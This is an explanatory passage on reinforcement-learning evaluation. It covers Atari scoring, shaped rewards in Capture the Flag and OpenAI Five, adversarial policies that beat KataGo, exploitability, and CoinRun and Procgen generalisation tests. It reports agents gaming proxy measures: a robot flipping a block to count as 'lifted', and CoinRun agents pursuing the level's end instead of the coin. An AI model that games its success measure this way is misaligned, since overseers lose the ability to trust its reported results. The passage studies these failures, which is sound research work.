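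MEME's evaluation was cleaner in one respect, because evaluation scores could not influence which policy the evaluators played. Only the actors' games updated the bandit, and the evaluators used its current best choice. But Kapturowski and colleagues tuned MEME's settings on eight of the 57 test games, including Skiing, Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge, so scores on those eight helped determine the settings. MEME also beat the baseline on all of the other 49 games. That is only a partial check on the tuning, because MEME's design started from Agent57, which DeepMind had already tested on the full set.

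They also repeated the experiment with sticky actions in both training and evaluation. MEME still passed the baseline on all 57 games, so its success did not depend on memorising fixed sequences of moves. But it needed 505 million frames instead of 390 million, and its mean score fell from 4,087% to 3,463%. The researchers suspect much of the decline came from the novelty reward, because sticky actions sometimes replace the agent's move and so give the action-prediction network wrong labels.

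### Atari evaluation in 2025 and 2026

According to Castro, many researchers considered the Atari benchmark saturated by 2025 because further gains had become hard. Some had turned to measuring how quickly agents learn, using a version of the benchmark that allows less than two hours of play per game, but agents had already exceeded the human baseline there too. Kapturowski and colleagues object that allowing so little play encourages work on games that need little exploration, since an agent may have no realistic chance of learning the others.

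Castro argues that Atari is still useful for studying why algorithms work, provided researchers specify exactly what they are testing. His experiments show that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change dramatically with the choice of games, and that results also depend on whether losing a life ends a training episode. Among popular software packages, Dopamine and Gymnasium let the episode continue by default, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 end it. Two researchers who report the raw score of the same algorithm on the same game may therefore have trained it on different tasks.

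Reward clipping, the oldest mismatch between training and test, is still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes clipped rewards as often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, but not the same as optimising the original score. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) trains Atari agents on rewards clipped to −1, 0 or +1 and reports the raw score, as Mnih and colleagues did in 2013. Its experiments use sticky actions, and the paper discloses that they repeat each move for 16 frames instead of the usual 4. Those agents can change their move only about four times a second, so their raw scores are not directly comparable with Agent57's.

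## Capture the Flag and Dota 2: shaped rewards checked against winning

Agent57's designers fixed a range of novelty weights in advance, and a bandit chose among them by game score. DeepMind's agents for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the first-person shooter Quake III Arena, changed the weights of their shaped rewards throughout training. For OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2, people set the weights at the start and changed them little afterwards. The canonical measure in both games is winning, but the agents learned mostly from other rewards.

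### Rewards that evolve

In Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents that played in teams of two and received only the screen image and the game's points. Points come from 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, getting tagged or conceding a capture. Each agent has its own weight for each kind of event, and these weights determine its reward.

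Training has two levels. At the inner level, reinforcement learning changes the agent's policy π to maximise

J_inner(π | w) = E[Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)],

where ρₜ is the event at step t and w(ρₜ) is the agent's weight for it. The outer level changes the weights w and the training settings φ, such as the learning rate, to maximise

J_outer(w, φ) = P(the agent's team wins after training with w and φ).

This is the optimal reward problem, with winning as the fitness.

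DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents, which played with and against each other. Periodically, the system picked two agents and used their Elo ratings to estimate how often a team of copies of one would beat a team of copies of the other. If the gap was large enough (the paper gives a threshold of 70%), the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network, reward weights and settings. Each copied value then had a 5% chance of moving up or down by 20%, and the agent had to play at least 1,000 games before it could change again.

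The researchers still decided which events were good and which were bad. They fixed the sign of each weight and started its size at a random value between 0.1 and 10. Because a change of 20% can't flip a sign, evolution determined only how much each event mattered. Early in training, agents put a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later that weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

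The inner level optimizes over a short horizon. Agents choose 15 actions a second and use a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward a minute away counts for only about a ten-thousandth of its value. Only the outer level covers the whole game. An agent whose reward weights lead it to chase tags instead of captures can collect plenty of reward, but it loses matches and is eventually overwritten.

### How much the evolved weights added

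Jaderberg and colleagues trained simpler agents for comparison. One received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned nothing. Another used the points that Quake III Arena awards by default, such as 6 for a capture and 1 for picking up the flag. It learned to play, but its performance levelled off below that of strong human players.

The effect of the evolved weights is clearest in two versions that both trained in a population and differed only in their rewards. The researchers tested them on a task that neither had trained on, in which two copies of an agent collect flags on unfamiliar maps without opponents:

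| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Default points, self-play | 9 |
| Default points, population | 14 |
| Evolved weights, population | 23 |
| The same, with a two-speed memory (the full agent) | 37 |

Evolved weights raised the number of flags collected without opponents from 14 to 23. The two-speed memory, a network in which one part updates more slowly than the other, added even more. This test covers only part of the game, but the full agent also had the highest rating in matches.

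The default points are a weak baseline, however. Quake's makers chose them to score human players, and DeepMind did not adjust them for learning, although they are labelled "hand tuned" in one caption. The experiment therefore doesn't show that evolving rewards works better than having an expert tune them carefully.

### Testing after win rate has done the selecting

Win rate decided which agents survived, so it was a selection signal. It also came from matches within the population, so it could rise while every agent shared the same weakness. The final test needed conditions that had played no part in selection, and Jaderberg and colleagues used held-out maps and opponents.

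A program generated a new indoor maze for each training game played indoors, and the researchers reserved some random seeds for testing. They also generated 1,000 outdoor landscapes and kept 10 of them for testing. Forty people with experience of first-person games then played on unfamiliar indoor maps, in teams drawn at random from people and agents. They did not know which kind of agent they were playing with and could not talk to each other. On average, a pair of people captured 16 fewer flags per game than a pair of agents. People beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had about a 5% chance of winning.

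The agents reacted faster and aimed better than people. They fired at a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people, and hit with 80% of their shots, compared with 48%. To find out how much accuracy mattered, the researchers discarded some of the agents' hits in games against one of Quake's built-in bots. With accuracy slightly below the human level, the agents still won 90% of these games, down from 100%, so good aim explains only part of their success.

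Two professional games testers then tried to find a weakness in the agents. They were winning consistently after six hours on one complex map, which was held out from training but stayed the same in every game. They had studied the agents' favourite routes, drawn maps and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. The paper's main text reports only the second result, and the first appears in the supplement. But the fixed map was a better test of how predictable the agents were, because the testers had time to learn the agents' habits, while the 40 people in the tournament had hardly any.

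### OpenAI Five's hand-written reward

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. Games last about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 steps for the agent. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) state their goal as maximising the chance of beating professional players, but they trained the agent on a shaped reward. Team members wrote this reward at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game, and made only small changes to it when the game itself changed.

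These are the main terms. A team reward goes to all five heroes, and the others go only to the hero concerned.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Team |
| Health rising from empty to full | 2 | Hero |
| Mana (magical energy) rising from empty to full | 0.75 | Hero |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | Hero |
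| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | Hero |

The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and they wanted to reduce the total reward.

The first of three adjustments makes the game zero-sum by subtracting the enemy heroes' average reward from each hero's own. If both teams collect gold at the same rate, the average hero gets no net reward. A win becomes worth +5 to the winners and −5 to the losers.

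Another adjustment reduces rewards as the game goes on. Heroes become far more powerful over time, so late fights produce much more gold and experience than early ones, and learning would otherwise concentrate on the end of the game. OpenAI multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(T/10), where T is the number of minutes played. After 40 minutes the factor is 0.13, so destroying a barracks is worth 0.78 instead of 6, while a win is still worth 5.

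The last one, "team spirit", determines how far heroes share their rewards. If hero i earns ρᵢ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

With τ = 0, each hero keeps the reward it earns, and with τ = 1, all five receive the average. Suppose one hero gains 600 gold, worth 3.6 points, and its teammates gain nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero gets 2.74 points and each teammate gets 0.22. The team's total is still 3.6, so sharing changes only who gets the reward. In short experiments, no sharing worked best at the very beginning, but some sharing worked better soon after. No sharing probably helped at first because it was easier to link each hero's reward to its own actions. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the training of OpenAI Five.

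### Did the shaping change the goal?

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged, but they point out that its guarantees do not apply to their reward.

The rewards for health and mana come closest to potential-based shaping, since a hero that loses health and then recovers it ends up with almost no net reward. The reward for damage to buildings also depends only on the state of the game. Subtracting the enemy's reward doesn't make these rewards any less potential-based, because the difference between two potentials is also a potential. The reward for gold is less like a potential, since a hero keeps it even after spending or losing the gold. The penalty for being in the wrong part of the map is not potential-based at all, because it accumulates every second the hero stays there.

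Even the health and building terms, which come closest to potential-based shaping, don't meet its requirements. The potential would have to return to zero at the end of the game, cancelling whatever reward the agents had accumulated from those terms, and OpenAI's reward doesn't do this. The time scaling also breaks the rule, because health lost at minute 10 counts for more than the same health regained at minute 20.

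This could alter play. Suppose a team can either win at minute 30 or spend another minute destroying a barracks first. OpenAI Five's discount had a time constant of 840 seconds by the end of training, so a minute's delay reduces the value of a reward by about 7%. Ignoring other terms, winning at once gives each hero 5. Waiting gives about 1.1 for the barracks and 4.7 for the later win, or 5.8 in total. Waiting therefore gives a higher expected reward even if it lowers the team's chance of winning by 8 percentage points.

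So the shaping changed the goal in principle, but it is less clear how much it affected actual play. Berner and colleagues think it probably influenced OpenAI Five's style, which at first relied on large early fights. But the final version did not generally take long to finish games, and it won one game against the world champions in only 21 minutes.

### Training on wins alone

Berner and colleagues tested whether the extra terms were necessary by running a small experiment with a reward only for winning or losing. To their surprise, the agent learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, although it needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward. It seemed to play the opening less effectively but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

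OpenAI measured playing strength with TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo. Its ratings set random play at 0, and a gap of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games. The agent trained only on wins reached 155, compared with about 100 for the hand-written program and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions. The comparison with OpenAI Five is unfair to the win-only reward, because OpenAI Five trained at a vastly larger scale.

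In Capture the Flag, the agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, although its games were much shorter than Dota 2 games. The discount may explain much of this difference. At the start of a Capture the Flag game, DeepMind's discount factor of 0.99 reduces a win to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ of its full value, so the result could influence only the last few seconds of play. OpenAI lengthened the discount's time constant from 180 seconds to an hour for its test. DeepMind's result therefore shows only that rewarding wins alone fails with a short horizon.

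### A rating based on earlier versions

During training, OpenAI could not keep asking professionals to play, so it rated each new version in games against a fixed pool of 83 reference agents. Most were earlier versions of OpenAI Five, which makes the rating vulnerable to the same self-play bias as AlphaGo's. The games also favoured recent versions, because Dota 2's developer, Valve, regularly changed the game and all the agents had to play the latest edition, including those that had learned an older one. OpenAI (2019) therefore qualifies its report that the April 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against the August 2018 version.

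OpenAI also used the rating to choose changes during training. It gave the agent control of new actions gradually, and if the rating fell, the developers undid the change and tried again more slowly. They adjusted settings such as the learning rate when progress stalled.

A second agent, Rerun, trained from scratch for two months with the final version of the code and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Rerun learned only from self-play, so OpenAI Five was a held-out opponent in the sense that games against it were never used to update Rerun's parameters. But the developers ended the run once Rerun had clearly overtaken OpenAI Five, and a win rate against one opponent is weak evidence of how Rerun would do against people.

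### Professionals and the public

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. Two wins are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true win rate as low as 22%. Its longer record is stronger evidence. After losing two exhibition games at the world championship in August 2018, OpenAI Five won all 12 of its listed games against four professional teams, including OG. If its strength was constant over those games, 12 straight wins would imply, at the same 95% level, a win rate of at least 78% against similar teams.

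These matches used a restricted version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes available and some items removed. The two teams take turns choosing heroes, and the pool was small enough for OpenAI to estimate the chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible line-ups. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 53% to 65% after the human team's first choice. Hero selection can matter a great deal. In an earlier exhibition, OpenAI Five won two games against strong players but lost the third, in which the audience deliberately gave it a bad line-up (OpenAI, 2018).

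Training under special rules could also shape OpenAI Five's style of play. Until August 2018, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that delivers items. In the normal game, each team has one courier, which can be killed. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018 results*, constant deliveries of healing items had led OpenAI Five to attack relentlessly. OpenAI changed this rule in training only four days before the exhibition games that OpenAI Five lost. The change may have contributed to those defeats, though OpenAI credits the system's later success to eight times as much training.

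An earlier OpenAI bot for one-against-one games was exploitable. At a public event, players tried to beat it by any means in over 1,000 games, and OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes three kinds of trick that worked. In one, the player lured the bot's stream of minor units into a chase around the map until the bot's undefended tower fell.

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI therefore let anyone play OpenAI Five in an event called Arena. It won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4%. People abandoned 3,140 of these games, some straight after choosing heroes, and OpenAI counted them all as wins. Excluding them lowers the win rate only to 99.0%. The 42 defeats came from 29 of the 3,193 teams. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that the first defeat came after 459 games and that one team won 10 games.

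That team had found a repeatable method. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI’s bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team's players used invisibility to attack buildings and escape before OpenAI Five could respond. They also bought items that damage buildings, and destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed, because OpenAI Five was slow to defend it. The reward already penalised losing buildings by subtracting the enemy's gains, so a more likely cause of the slow defence is that self-play opponents rarely attacked this way.

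OpenAI Five had some weaknesses that no reward could fix. Fixed scripts chose which items it bought and controlled its courier, so it could not learn to buy items to counter an opponent's tactics. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called the scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", but thought the system could learn to handle invisibility. He also told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats ordinary game bots.

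Arena tested exploitability more directly than AlphaStar's anonymous ladder games did, because players knew their opponent, could challenge it repeatedly and shared what they learned. But it lasted only four days, and most teams played just a few games. The team with 10 wins shows that there can be a way to beat an agent repeatedly even when its overall win rate is 99%.

### Rewards learned from a performance measure

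In both projects, people chose which events to reward. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023) starts instead from a measure of overall performance, such as a combination of a computer network's speed and delay. Its method alternates between training a reward network, so that the total reward over an episode predicts the performance measure, and training a policy on the learned reward. In the second phase, it makes several slightly different policy updates and keeps the policy that scores best on the real measure.

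The method beat the winner of a 2020 competition in simulated driving. But it uses the same measure to evaluate the policy, train the reward and select among policies. In Capture the Flag, win rate was used only to select among policies.

Language models can now write the reward as program code. In *Eureka*, GPT-4 proposes rewards for simulated robots, a training algorithm tries them out, and a separate measure of task success scores the results. GPT-4 then uses feedback from training to revise the best candidates. This search resembles DeepMind's evolution of reward weights, except that it can change the whole formula.

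In *Eureka* (2023), machine-written rewards matched or beat those written by human experts on every task in the Isaac set and on 15 of 20 tasks that required dexterous hands. With the weaker GPT-3.5, results were worse but still matched or beat the human level on most Isaac tasks. A rival method, L2R, had access to some of the same building blocks as the human experts, but it did worse than a single round of *Eureka* that tried the same number of rewards.

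Most of the successful rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. This suggests that the experts' rewards were not close to the best available for training. It also means that reading a reward's code may not reveal whether the reward is sound. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) lists three desirable properties of a designed reward: it should keep the best policies the same, speed up learning and be easy to interpret. A search that keeps the highest-scoring rewards favours only fast learning towards the success measure.

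The outcome therefore depends on how good that measure is. If the measure counts a block as "lifted" whenever the block's centre is above a certain height, a search over many rewards may find one that teaches the robot to flip the block on its edge. Training a new robot with the winning reward would show whether the high score was luck, but flipping the block would still count as lifting it. Detecting the flipping requires a different measure or someone watching the robot.

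### Learning rules tested on new environments

The outer level can go further and change the learning algorithm itself. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) examined whether a machine could find alternatives to basic concepts such as value functions. DeepMind's DiscoRL, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), does this on a much larger scale. It trains a population of agents in many environments at once. At the inner level, each agent updates its policy and a set of predictions by following a shared rule. The outer level adjusts that rule so that agents that learn with it collect more reward.

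The researchers did not specify what the predictions should mean, but found that the predictions carried information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how random the agent's choices would become.

The Disco57 rule came from the 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the rule scored an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, where 1 is the human baseline, and beat earlier rules designed by people. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so failures on the hardest games may not affect it.

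Although new agents learned each Atari game from scratch, the discovery process had already adapted the rule to those games, so the Atari score is not a held-out result for the rule. Environments that played no part in the discovery are a better test, and Disco57 also worked well on three such benchmarks: ProcGen, a set of games with generated levels; Crafter, a survival game; and NetHack, a dungeon game. These results are good evidence that the rule was not merely fitted to Atari.

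A second rule, Disco103, came from a larger and more varied set of environments and was stronger still. But environments used for discovery can no longer serve as tests, so a higher score for Disco103 is evidence of a more general rule only on benchmarks that neither rule had used. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a severe lack of experiments comparing different ways of learning such algorithms.

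## KataGo: a high rating that missed a losing strategy

Within four days, one team of players found a repeatable way to beat OpenAI Five. To look for such a weakness in KataGo, an open-source Go program, researchers trained a second program against it. The second program lost to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that was much stronger than any human player.

### Extra predictions and a preference for points

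KataGo learns by self-play starting from random moves, like AlphaGo Zero. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) aimed to greatly reduce the computation this requires. The result of a game gives little information about which part of the board decided it, so KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each point at the end, the final score and the opponent's next move. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership error is largest in that corner, which helps training correct that misjudgment.

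These predictions add terms to the loss, so they are part of the training objective. The ownership and next-move predictions only help the network learn and are not used to choose moves. In two-day test runs, removing the ownership and score predictions lowered the rating from 1,329 to 1,139. Without them, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach 1,139.

The score prediction has a second use that does change which moves KataGo prefers. AlphaGo Zero's search maximised only the chance of winning, while KataGo's search maximises

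u = ±1 + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, x is the final score difference, x₀ is the difference KataGo predicts when the search begins, b is the width of the board and c is 0.4 (0.5 in the first two days of training). Wu added the second term to make KataGo more useful for handicap games and for analysing human games.

Suppose KataGo expects to win by 10 points on a 19-by-19 board. A safe move guarantees that result, for a utility of 1. A risky move leads either to a win by 29 points, worth 1.2, or to a loss by 10, worth −1.21. By this formula, the risky move is better if it wins more than about 92% of the time, even though the safe move always wins. The policy network learns to imitate the search, so it also learns this preference for points, although matches count only wins.

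### A rating based on similar programs

Wu calculated KataGo's rating from about 21,000 games involving versions of KataGo, Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo. Each program used 1,600 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the search and usually adds one position to the tree. KataGo also played three 400-game matches against ELF under different search and time settings, and won 60% to 64% of the games in each. Training KataGo had taken about a fiftieth of the computing power used to train ELF.

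The matches are good evidence that KataGo was stronger than ELF, a held-out opponent. But ELF and Leela Zero had also learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero, so all three programs could have the same weakness. KataGo's gate, which required 100 wins in 200 games, compared only versions of KataGo.

### Training against a frozen copy

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained their attacker with a modified version of KataGo's training method. The attacker played every training game against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it predicted the reply by querying KataGo's network, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

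An attacker that starts with random moves would lose almost every game to the full KataGo. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak checkpoint and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once it could beat KataGo's strongest network playing without search, they gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the territory that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, and the attacker ended the game by passing too. The games used Tromp-Taylor scoring, as KataGo's training had, so the scattered stones counted as alive and KataGo received no points for the territory around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247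 times, while estimating its chance of winning at more than 99.5%.

A modest amount of search was enough to defeat this trick. The researchers also blocked it directly, by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The patched version won all 1,000 of its test games against the first attacker. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it found a different weakness that worked even against deep search:

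| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| Patched | 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| Original | 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. More search helped KataGo against the attacker, which used only 600 visits. But it was not a practical defence, because at ten million visits a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

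### The ring of stones

The new attacker first builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game, KataGo could save the ring with moves that a person might find after a few months of play, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The researchers took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move. It chose a losing move in all five.

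Apart from this trick, the attacker plays badly. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat it. On the Go server KGS, it played more than 2,300 games against the public and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search assumed that human opponents would play like KataGo, which may have made it play somewhat worse, but Wang and colleagues doubt that modeling people better would have helped much.

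People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and an expert player, learned it from the attacker's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS, which was based on KataGo, and beat it even after giving it nine handicap stones. With that handicap, a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent. He also beat Leela Zero when it was set to 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used the trick against ELF. The programs in KataGo's rating pool therefore shared its weakness.

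### Three defences and the attacks that followed

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This training worked well against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website, reports that the May 2023 network beat that attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the new networks, it could win again, in 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

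Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its judgement from local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. For each defended program, they trained new attackers:

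| Defence | New attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
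| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attacker won 97% at 4,096 visits against the undefended KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network also fell with deeper search, to 27% at 65,536 visits. However, every defended program still lost most of its games to some new attacker at one or more of the search settings in the table.

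In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo then tries to recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move. This lets the attacker rescue a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

The ring attacks differ mainly in the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People find all of them about equally easy to answer, but a network trained to resist one often fails against the next. The transformer result shows that convolutional networks are not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is also to blame, because a program whose only opponent is equally strong and chooses moves the same way may never explore such positions. Their argument is by elimination, and they leave open whether a much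 deeper transformer or another design would avoid the problem.

### Equal ratings, certain losses

KataGo's rating correctly summarised its results against the programs in the pool. But a good average against one set of opponents doesn't limit how badly a player can do against an opponent outside that set. Even including the attacker in the pool might hardly have changed the average. If a program wins 90% of its games against each of 99 opponents and 3% against one more, its average falls only from 90% to about 89%.

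The results are also non-transitive, meaning that they form a cycle: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. An extreme case with three players shows how much a rating can hide:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| C | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

All three have the same average and therefore the same rating, so the Elo formula predicts an even game between any two of them, but each player is certain to lose to one of the others. Now add a player D who picks the strategy of A, B or C at random before each game. D scores 50% on average against each of them, so it has the same rating, but no opponent can expect to win more than half the games against D.

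Exploitability measures this difference. It is the score of a best-responding opponent, one that plays as well as possible against this particular player, compared with the score that perfect play would guarantee. If π is the player, σ is any opponent, u(σ, π) is the opponent's expected result with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the result under perfect play, then

exploitability(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π) − v.

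When both players take each colour equally often, v is 0. A, B and C then have an exploitability of 1, the maximum, and D has an exploitability of 0.

Exploitability is a different canonical measure from win rate against a pool, and no one can compute it exactly for a game as large as Go. Any attacker's result gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best possible opponent does at least as well. Wang and colleagues' 97.3% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.973 − 0.027 ≈ 0.95 for the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. A failed attack does not give an upper bound, since a different attacker might succeed. AlphaStar's exploiter agents searched for weaknesses in the same way during training.

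A replica of AlphaZero also had high measured exploitability. Wang and colleagues report that an opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues won 90% of games against the replica when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the methods used against both programs need reinforcement learning and compute-intensive search. It proposes MADRID, which uses less compute because it searches for situations in which an agent does badly, without training an opponent. Such a situation reveals a mistake, but an opponent can exploit the mistake only if it can bring about that situation in a real game.

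### Many games against a fixed copy

One reply is that these attacks depend on advantages few real opponents have. The ring attacker trained on about a million games against versions of KataGo that never adapted, using 14% of the computing power that had trained KataGo. It could also query KataGo's network during every search. A person who plays an unfamiliar program once has none of these advantages. If all opponents are like that person, win rate against a representative pool is the more relevant measure.

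An attack can also work poorly against networks it wasn't trained against. As the first attacker trained against the strongest KataGo network, its win rate against an earlier, weaker network fell to about 22%. The ring attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF, neither of which it had trained against. Frequent updates or limits on the number of games could therefore make an attack much harder.

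The reply is weaker when anyone can download the program, as with KataGo, or when its owner runs the same version for a long time. It also matters less once someone has found a strategy that people can learn. Pelrine's opponent on KGS was a separate bot whose network he could not query, and he did not need a million games against it. An attacker can run the search once on an open program, and others can then use the resulting strategy against similar programs.

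Updates don't solve the problem if the attacker can train again after each one. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them, but a new attacker could still beat the final version. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defence that updates the program while attackers are still learning to exploit it, so they no longer have a fixed copy to train against.

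## CoinRun, Procgen and ARC-AGI-3: testing on levels and games not used in training

KataGo lost games involving rings of stones, a pattern missing from its self-play. The levels and maps an agent trains on can have similar gaps. Agent57's raw Atari scores excluded its training bonuses, but they came from the same 57 games it had trained on. An agent can earn a high raw score on a familiar level through skill or memory, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

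Suppose an agent has memorised routes through a share m of its training levels, and succeeds on any other level with probability g. Its success rate is m + (1 − m)g on the training levels and g on new ones, so the gap between them is m(1 − g). With m = 0.8 and g = 0.6, the agent succeeds on 92% of its training levels but only 60% of new ones. Only testing on new levels would reveal this gap, even if every bonus were removed from the score.

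### Levels generated from seeds

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. The coin gives the only reward, and the level ends when the character gets the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same level, so researchers can train an agent on one list of seeds and test it on others.

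Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited number. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and even those trained on 16,000 still did worse on new levels. Procgen, which the same group presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), extends the method to 16 games. Its generator varies the layout, the artwork, and when and where objects appear. In some of these games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on their training levels.

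Researchers usually train on far fewer levels to keep the test difficult. *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows the common practice of training on the first 200 levels of each Procgen game and testing on the full range, of which those 200 are a negligible part. The reported result is an average over 100 episodes at the end of training, not a peak score like Agent57's.

A low score on new levels can also mean that the levels are hard. To separate this from the effect of a limited training set, *Instance based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels with an agent trained on an unlimited supply. All the agents face the same difficulty in the test, so any shortfall from the latter agent's score is due to the limited training set.

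Level generation also lets developers easily replace a set of test seeds after tuning an agent on it. But the same generator produces the training and test levels, so anything it keeps constant is the same in both.

### The coin that never moved

CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random accessible place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

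The reward was correct, since the coin was exactly what the designers wanted. But it could not distinguish between two goals. Let R_coin be a reward for touching the coin and R_end a reward for reaching the right-hand end. When the coin stands at the end, an agent earns one exactly when it earns the other, so for every policy π,

E[R_coin | π, coin at the end] = E[R_end | π, coin at the end].

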